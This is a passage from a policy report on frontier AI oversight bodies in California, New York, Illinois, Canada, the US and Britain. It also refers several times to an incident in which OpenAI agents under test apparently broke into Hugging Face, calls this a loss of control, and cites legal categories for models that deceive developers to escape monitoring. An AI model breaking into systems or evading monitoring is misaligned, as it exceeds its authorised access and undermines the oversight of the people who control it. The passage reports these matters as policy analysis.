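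The agency said it had narrowed the rules to simplify them and reduce costs for businesses, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. In April, nearly 30 unions, privacy organisations and digital rights groups had urged it not to weaken the rules. EPIC (2025), which joined their letter, objected that the board had already removed rights the earlier draft would have given Californians. About two weeks later, EPIC blamed pressure from the technology industry, some legislators and Newsom. Before the agency held listening sessions around the state, businesses and their associations had written 90 percent of the comments on the draft rules, LAist reports. Businesses were not satisfied either, and CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, predicted that the final rules would significantly harm the economy.

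California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the rules under the state's employment discrimination law, was regulating some of the same tools. Its rules have been in force since 1 October 2025 and cover software that makes or helps someone make decisions about hiring, pay or promotion. Employers must keep the data for four years, and evidence that they tested for bias can help them in court.

If a recruiter studies each ranking the software produces and sometimes overrules it, the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions would not apply. The employer would not have to explain the ranking or offer a way to opt out. The council's rules would apply, and a rejected applicant could still bring a discrimination claim, but would be less likely to find out that software had played any part. The council met less resistance, probably because it was applying an old ban on discrimination to new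 tools, whereas the privacy agency was defining rights that nobody had used before.

The legislature, which had claimed the authority to make AI policy, later passed the No Robo Bosses Act. The act, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Employers in California may therefore have to check the same software against privacy, discrimination and labour law.

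### What happened to the Frontier Model Division

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and not release it if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

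The bill would also have created a Frontier Model Division. The version described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* placed it in the state's Department of Technology. In June an Assembly committee moved it to the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration, and put it under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), one seat on the board was for the AI industry and another for the open-source community. The division would have charged developers fees to cover its costs. It could not have licensed models or sued anyone, but it would have advised the attorney general on possible violations and, from 2027, decided how much computing brought a model under the law.

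The clearest request to remove the division came from Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated. On 23 July 2024 the company told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes, including eliminating the division (Anthropic 2024). It argued that the new regulator would have a broad, vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models, and that its opinions or politics might lead it to harm start-ups as well as large developers. Anthropic proposed that companies should design and publish their own safety plans, and that the state should step in mainly if a company lied about its plan or a catastrophe happened.

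This argument had some force in 2024. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to one product launch had exposed many ambiguities, so a state office might well have locked in the wrong practices. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and the bill dealt with disasters that could cost $500 million or far more. Waiting for a catastrophe also means the state learns about weak precautions only after they have failed.

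Wiener removed the division in the amendments of 15 August. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin attributes the change to stakeholders who worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments kept the board and expanded it to nine members, with more expertise on weapons and cybersecurity. A week later Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain.

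The table shows where the division's work went under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and then under SB 53, the law California passed a year later.

| Task | SB 1047 in June 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive reports of safety incidents | Frontier Model Division, within 72 hours | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days |
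| Receive statements of compliance | Frontier Model Division | Attorney general | None required |
| Update which models the law covers | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | The legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Set standards for auditors | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency | No audits required |
| Sue developers | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

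Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) mentions the board only when summarising the bill. He mainly objected that the bill chose models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and pointed to the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) was preparing. But the institute could not order companies to follow that guidance.

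The privacy agency's draft rules, published less than two months later, covered almost exactly what Newsom had found missing, since they regulated software based on the decisions it made and the personal data it used. In April 2025 he pressed the agency to narrow them. He had thus opposed one proposal for ignoring how companies use AI and then another that regulated it. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because a governor can favour rules on high-risk uses and still think a particular draft too costly.

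### SB 53 and the Office of Emergency Services

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and in 2025 Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model.

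Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. If people are in imminent danger, developers must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. Members of the public can report incidents too. The office has to review what developers send, but the law gives it no power to test a model.

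The attorney general can sue large developers that fail to publish the required documents, mislead the public about compliance, break their own frameworks or fail to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest of these developers. Whistleblowers are the only private parties who can sue, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

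The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the provisions that legislators removed or weakened before the final vote. They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, so only a new statute can change its coverage. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

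Late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the result. An engineer on another team who reports a suspected violation can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but one who reports a danger that breaks no law may have no protection under either statute. This makes it harder for the attorney general to learn what developers leave out of their reports.

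The number of incidents developers reported in 2026 is not yet public. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature its first anonymised summary on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due the same day.

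The year's best-known incidents may not appear in the first of those summaries. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI's models were in a test when the break-in began, though that test may not have been designed to provoke deception.

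### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, which made the attorney general the main recipient of developers' reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought most of the duties into line with California's. Unlike California's law, they also created a new office for frontier developers, inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers.

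The office will receive the reports in place of the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It can also write rules to carry out the act. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours. The attorney general can still sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

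A financial regulator is an unusual choice to handle questions about biological weapons, and the law firm Alston & Bird notes that DFS will now oversee AI developers that have nothing to do with finance. But DFS already inspects and fines large companies, and it funds much of its work by charging the firms it supervises. Since 2017 it has also enforced detailed cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers, which must report incidents within 72 hours. An emergency office normally has little experience supervising uncooperative companies.

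Illinois, like California, chose an emergency agency to administer its frontier AI law, but it also requires audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The state's combined emergency management and homeland security agency administers it in consultation with the attorney general, according to the accounting firm KPMG. Large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, and Illinois is the first state to require this, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later. It reserves AI regulation to the state, so Chicago cannot write its own rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

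Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for each state, so their laws may together set a national standard unless Congress preempts them.

### Adding frontier duties to an existing body

These laws were enacted, but the Frontier Model Division was never created. There is little evidence, though, that legislators can regulate frontier AI only if they avoid creating a new agency. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even after the division was removed from it. SB 53 passed without a new agency, but it also omitted the mandatory audits and heavy penalties that developers had fought. In New York, a governor who wanted a narrower law accepted a new office as part of the bargain, perhaps because it would sit within a department she already controlled.

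Existing bodies can also acquire expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's main purpose as producing evidence for later policy, with companies disclosing their practices and public bodies checking them. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Another went to Anthropic and an adviser went to OpenAI, which suggests a state office will have to compete hard for such people.

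Supporters of the light approach see its limits as a strength. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* credits SB 53 with leaving room for experiment by not requiring approval before release. The summer's break-ins made that case harder to make. By August, OpenAI, which SB 53 covers, was asking California to amend the law and expand its safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

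The gap that the break-ins exposed comes more from the wording of SB 53 than from the choice of office that receives the reports. SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and its examples included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's controls. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified. SB 1047 as passed had no Frontier Model Division, so the report would have gone to the attorney general. New York's new office will use the same narrow definition as SB 53, according to the text reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office can write rules, but it probably can't use them to change the statute.

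A specialised office matters more after a report arrives, because somebody then has to judge whether the company's account is complete. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can read the report and the attorney general can sue over it, but neither has a clear duty to examine the model. New York's office is more likely to fill that role, though it has not yet opened a case.

California has since started to rebuild parts of the division. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which put the Government Operations Agency in charge of registering AI auditors and approving a smaller group of independent verification organisations. Legislators had moved similar work on auditors to the same agency in August 2024. The new laws do not require any developer to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent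 AI Auditors*, but an audit can reduce a company's legal liability. A lenient auditor could therefore help a careless developer in court.

Nine days later, Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) sped up both laws and convened experts to propose stronger ones. The experts were to consider placing verifiers inside frontier laboratories, requiring a shutdown switch, and making losses of control like the Hugging Face break-in reportable incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that Newsom had vetoed outside audits and a shutdown requirement two years earlier. He asked the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services for recommendations by 16 November and raised the possibility of a special legislative session. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably have to decide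 whether two agencies with other jobs are enough to carry out the recommendations.

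## Canada's AI bill and the commissioner it never created

California legislators tried to save SB 1047 by removing its proposed regulator. Canada's government kept the AI commissioner proposed in Bill C-27, but the bill never reached a final vote. Introduced in June 2022, it combined an AI law with an overdue privacy reform. The House of Commons industry committee held 34 meetings on the bill and was still working on the privacy part when it last considered it, in September 2024. The bill lapsed the following January.

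### A commissioner inside the ministry

François-Philippe Champagne, the minister of innovation, science and industry, introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. It contained three statutes (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022, *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*). The first would have replaced Canada's 2000 law on how companies handle personal data and let the Privacy Commissioner, an independent officer who reports to Parliament, issue binding orders. The second would have created a tribunal to hear appeals from the commissioner's decisions and impose fines. Both came from a 2020 bill that lapsed before the 2021 election. The third, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), was new.

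In November 2020, the Privacy Commissioner's office proposed regulating AI through amendments to the privacy law. The government instead made its industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, responsible for regulating AI.

AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, but the 2022 text left the government to define those systems later by regulation. The act would not have applied to government institutions or to products under the direction of the defence minister or the intelligence agencies.

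Only one section of the bill dealt with the commissioner. The minister could designate a senior official as AI and Data Commissioner and delegate powers to that official, except the power to make regulations, but did not have to appoint anyone. A commissioner would have had only the delegated powers, so the minister could presumably have overruled any decision by taking the power back.

Champagne proposed to change this in November 2023. The table compares the 2022 bill with his amendments, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) sent to the committee.

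| Power | Bill of June 2022 | Amendments of November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents from a company | Minister | Commissioner |
| Audit a company | Minister could order the company to audit itself or hire an auditor | Commissioner could also conduct the audit, enter offices and test systems |
| Order a company to correct a violation | Minister | Minister |
| Order a company to shut down a dangerous system | Minister | Minister |

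The amendments would have let the minister request an audit, but required the commissioner to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would have given the commissioner some independence in investigations, but the minister would still have decided whether to act on the results, and would have exercised the commissioner's powers whenever the post was empty. The amendments did not give the commissioner a fixed term or protection against dismissal.

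They also brought general-purpose systems into the bill, without a computing threshold like those in California and the EU. Before releasing such a system, a company would have had to assess its foreseeable uses, test its safeguards and have a qualified third party check its compliance. But the duties began only when a company made a system available, so they probably would not have covered a break-in during internal testing, like the one at Hugging Face.

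### Thirty-four meetings

The dispute over combining privacy and AI in one bill began before the bill reached committee. In November 2022 the New Democratic Party (NDP), a left-wing opposition party, asked the Speaker for a separate vote on the AI part. The government replied that privacy protection was "a unifying theme" of the whole bill, according to openparliament.ca. The Speaker sided with the NDP and divided the question, with one vote on the two privacy parts and another on the AI part, according to the journal of the House of Commons.

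The two votes on 24 April 2023 had almost the same result, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and the whole bill then went to the industry committee. An NDP member had already complained that only the government could split the bill for separate study, according to openparliament.ca (2022). Champagne's government kept C-27 whole, whereas the sponsors of the Great American AI Act in Washington divided their draft.

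The committee first met on the bill on 26 September 2023, according to the timetable in the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). Champagne told members that day that he would amend both the privacy and AI parts, and a week later he sent an outline. One member objected that witnesses could comment only on legal text, yet were being asked to trust a letter. The committee had agreed to wait for the AI amendments until its hearings turned to AI, but it had held ten meetings by the time the amendments arrived on 28 November. Two days later it debated a motion to split the bill. Conservatives argued that the AI part was weak, lacked consultation and could delay the privacy reform, according to openparliament.ca (2023).

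Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne gave the committee 15 recommendations. He wanted the law to recognise privacy as a fundamental right and to require companies to assess privacy risks before high-risk uses of data, a requirement that would have covered many AI systems. He also warned that the tribunal would add a layer of review, and preferred that appeals go to the courts.

Civil society groups objected most to the AI part of the bill. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, proposed 19 amendments and said the government should consider withdrawing the bill. Coalitions that included the Canadian Civil Liberties Association asked the government to remove AIDA from the bill and consult the public. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, called for proper consultation with Indigenous peoples in its *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*. The package also includes complaints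 by the Assembly of First Nations about the lack of an independent AI commissioner and the "chilling" exemption for defence and intelligence agencies.

Companies had narrower complaints, at least as Champagne's ministry summarised them. Developers did not want responsibility for what customers did with a system after buying it. Businesses wanted definitions that matched those of Canada's trading partners, and the ministry had heard warnings about "burdensome regulatory overlap". Many of Champagne's changes addressed these complaints. He adopted a definition of AI close to the OECD's, gave developers and operators separate duties, and left out medical devices, which Canada's health ministry already reviews. The commissioner would also have exchanged information with the regulators of banking, competition, telecoms and privacy.

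One amendment, Champagne's list of high-impact uses, created a new dispute because it included software that moderates or ranks content on social media and search engines. His ministry said this was meant to prevent bias. A Conservative member argued that it would let the ministry go much further, and cited a speech in which the ministry's top official linked the provision to online misinformation.

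In April 2024 the committee began going through the bill clause by clause. The chair noted that 155 more amendments to clause 2 alone remained after the one under discussion. Clause 2 contained the entire new privacy act, and AIDA came much later, at clause 39. In May the Conservatives asked the full House to divide the bill into three. The governing Liberals called this a delaying tactic.

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology held its last meeting on C-27 on 26 September 2024. *Evidence Number 136* (2024) records that the chair thanked the ministry's officials for coming but had "little hope" that they would be asked any questions. Members discussed the bill's text for a few minutes, considering a Conservative amendment that would have given the tribunal's powers to the Privacy Commissioner. Then a Conservative moved a motion on electric vehicle subsidies, and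 the chair let the officials go. The committee had already agreed to turn to a study of credit cards while the parties negotiated over the tribunal. It had not returned to C-27 by 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended both the session and the bill.

### Why the bill failed

Combining privacy and AI in one bill did the clearest damage. The committee got stuck on the tribunal, a privacy body with no role under AIDA, and the AI part had to wait. At the last meeting, NDP member Brian Masse called the tribunal "really the major blocking point", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*. He doubted that the committee could "legitimately get to the AI stuff" but thought the privacy measures could still be saved. A separate AI bill would not have had to wait for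 the tribunal, but it might still have struggled, because the same committee would probably have received it and the government had no majority there.

The accusations of filibuster, or deliberate delay by talking, are only partly convincing. In April 2024 Ryan Turnbull, who spoke for the government on the committee, said it looked "very much like a filibuster" when a Conservative asked about AI amendments during a debate on the first privacy amendment. By September Masse was accusing the government of delay, and Turnbull denied that the long debate over the tribunal, in which he had taken part, was a filibuster. The opposition won a vote that morning by 6 to 5. If it also had the votes to remove the tribunal, the Liberals had a reason to keep talking. The Conservatives used committee time on other subjects too, so neither side can blame the other for all of the delay.

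Critics of the commissioner had a good case, and Champagne's ministry acknowledged in its letter the concern that a minister responsible for economic development would have a conflict of interest when enforcing the law. The committee never voted on the commissioner, so this weakness cannot have stopped the bill directly. But it gave opponents a reason to want the AI part removed, and it was one of the faults that forced the government to rewrite AIDA midway through the hearings.

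Poor consultation had a similar effect. If the ministry had settled the list of high-impact systems and the commissioner's role before June 2022, witnesses could have discussed the actual proposal from the start. The committee still lost less time to the late text than to the tribunal, since members had finished hearing witnesses by the spring of 2024.

The bill died in January 2025 because of the political calendar, but it had already been stalled for more than three months. It still needed a report to the House, a final vote there and the Senate's approval. Much of the delay came earlier, as 15 of the bill's nearly 31 months passed before the committee first met. In Canada the government largely controls the House's timetable, and it took ten months to bring the bill to its first vote. Champagne, a member of that government, later told the committee in 2023 that the consequences of delay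 would be significant.

### What exists in late 2026

Canada has no general AI statute, and its privacy regulators act under the laws C-27 would have replaced or supplemented. The federal commissioner opened an investigation into ChatGPT in April 2023, and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined it the next month. In January 2026 Dufresne extended an inquiry into X to cover Grok's sexualised images. But the federal commissioner's powers are weak. When the same four offices concluded in 2021 that Clearview AI had broken Canadian privacy law, the three provinces later issued binding orders, while the federal commissioner could only make recommendations.

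Other regulators are filling gaps in their own fields. For example, the federal banking regulator is considering minimum standards for banks because frontier models and AI agents create new risks (Chouiekh, 2026, *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks*).

The government's new privacy bill, C-36, leaves out both AIDA and the tribunal, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, introduced the bill on 15 June 2026. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the future of Canada’s federal private sector privacy law* reports that companies would have to explain to people any software prediction or decision that could significantly affect them. This would cover a rejected loan but not a model's ability to attack a computer network. The bill was still at second reading in mid-November, according to McCarthy Tétrault's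 *Bill C-36 And The Workplace* (2026).

C-36 would move oversight of private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner to a new commission of five cabinet appointees. A companion bill, C-34, would make the same commission responsible for online safety. *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* (2026), by the law professor Geist, calls this a serious loss of independence and points out that the EU, Britain and Australia keep the two jobs in separate bodies. Geist also asks whether the change could endanger the EU decision that lets personal data flow freely to Canada, which depends on Canada having an independent privacy authority. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* (2026) objects that the commission would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment. Dufresne has been more restrained. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner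 of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), he welcomed the bill's stronger enforcement powers and noted, without criticism, that they would go to the new commission.

Solomon has promised "a regulator with teeth" and fines in the billions, according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*. The article gives the maximum fine as $10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, so only a company with more than $33 billion in yearly revenue could be fined a billion dollars. The new commission would have more legal protection than AIDA's commissioner, because it would be a separate body with its own powers. But the complaint about a conflict of interest has become stronger since 2022. In the autumn of 2026 the government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without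 ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is the only federal body created specifically for advanced AI. The government launched it in November 2024, while C-27 was stalled, with $50 million over five years. Like the proposed commissioner, it belongs to the industry ministry, but it does research and has no power to inspect a company or demand access to a model. It needed a budget but no statute, so a committee dispute could not hold it up. The amended AIDA would have paired this kind of research expertise with a commissioner who could enter a developer's offices and run tests.

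The institute works with foreign governments, and on 13 October 2026 Canada renewed a partnership on AI security with Britain (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026)). On 3 December Solomon gave the institute another $2 million for research on cyber defence, days after the government disclosed an apparent AI-enabled attack on its own systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. He also called for an international AI safety board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that he did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the board would be set up.

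## The US and British government centres that test frontier models

CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain both date from November 2023. Like Canada's smaller AI Safety Institute, which came later, they were set up without a statute. Both test frontier models with the developers' consent, and neither can order a company to do anything. By late 2026 the British institute had several times CAISI's funding and was publishing awkward findings about the newest American models. CAISI had stopped publishing its model assessments and had no permanent director. The head of an intelligence agency had the authority to decide which models deserved special attention from the US government.

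### A centre that no statute created

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Within days, the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* announced a US AI Safety Institute to evaluate the most advanced models. The department placed it in NIST, which is not a regulator. Congress did not create the institute, but the spending law for fiscal 2024 included $10 million to set it up, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*.

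In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that others had used national security as a pretext for regulation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reports that CAISI would still test models, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of foreign rivals and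 oppose burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. Its evaluations of national security risks would be unclassified.

STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents other than statutes. The US centre then took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its name and tasks were easy to change because no law fixes either.

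CAISI nevertheless reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that its testers could find out what the models were able to do, including things they would normally refuse to do. Specialists from other agencies took part through a task force CAISI convened, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

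### The director who lasted four days

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. That decision led officials who had paid little attention to CAISI to want a say in how the government examined such models.

Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it declined to relax some of its limits on military use. The White House removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's July account, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Some officials believed the dispute with Anthropic was the reason, according to unnamed people quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.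 Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned within a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director of CAISI since then.

By May the spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over who should test models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). That month the announcement of the three new agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The Journal's sources said the White House had told CAISI to take it down while officials finished an executive order.

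Trump called off the first planned signing of the executive order on AI innovation and security because he did not want the government to slow innovation. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, finds two main differences between the May draft and the signed order. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order set the limit at 30. The final order also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult.

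### What Executive Order 14409 does

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Much of it concerns the defence of government networks, but section 3 sets up a process for frontier models. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
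2. The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether a particular model crosses the threshold.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

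The order gives the Commerce Department a limited role. The agencies in charge must consult it, through the head of NIST, when they design the tests and the voluntary framework. The order requires the NSA director to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials on whether a given model is covered, but it does not mention Commerce there. Commerce's testing office, which has completed more than 40 evaluations, therefore has no guaranteed part in that decision.

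Section 3 also says that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for AI models. A company can refuse to submit its model and still release it, but the NSA can judge the model without the company's agreement, and may or may not tell the company the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026): "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The label carries no legal penalty, so its effect will depend on whether customers, insurers and other agencies start to rely on it.

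The order deals only with cyber capabilities. A model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was unremarkable at hacking would fall below the threshold. The order also provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not specify which organisation should do the technical work of building the tests.

### CAISI goes quiet

About a week after the signing, the Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. The sources described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in evaluating models. The sources said other officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI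 was already doing. A national security memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June mentioned security officials but not CAISI in its section on AI threats.

OpenAI sided with CAISI and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. An OpenAI executive told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing and already had relationships with the leading companies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, worried less about which agency did the testing than that an overzealous process could delay new models.

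Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June to ask that CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and that the government publish its research where possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

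CAISI's halt on publication appears to apply to reports on particular models, the ones a buyer or a legislator would most want to read. The centre continued to test models internally, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guide to evaluating "uplift", meaning how much a model improves what a person can do.

Those tests seem to have had little influence on the government's most forceful decision about a frontier model that year. In June the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and it later lifted the restrictions. CAISI is in the same department and appears to have tested the model only days before it went offline. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among Bessent, Sacks, Lutnick, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. No rule linked the department's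 export powers to CAISI's testing.

### A framework that only its participants can read

On 4 August, White House staff went through the completed voluntary framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The administration did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders know of its contents from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

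A model is reportedly covered if it is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several offices conduct the review. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release, and that their own employees would have only limited access to them during the 30 days. If companies follow it, this limit on access would restrict how a developer uses an unreleased model internally, which few other American rules do. It would also come late, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were testing a model still in development.

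The framework leaves out open models, which is hard to justify on security grounds. Testing before release matters more for open models because a company can withdraw a closed model if testers later find a problem, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open models, would hardly have volunteered for an NSA review, but American ones might have. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies they were considering an extension to open models. The administration also wanted American open models to succeed commercially. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that Cairncross told a security conference on the day of the meeting that he hoped the whole world would prefer them.

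Later that month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not name any company or say whether the agency had yet received an unreleased model. Access could mean testing a model for dangers or using it for the agency's own work. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the NSA was already trying out a version of Mythos, both to test the defences of military networks and to see how well it found weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA therefore judges whether a model is dangerously good at hacking while also having its own use for that skill. That experience makes it a well-informed judge, but it may be reluctant to see a developer train the ability away.

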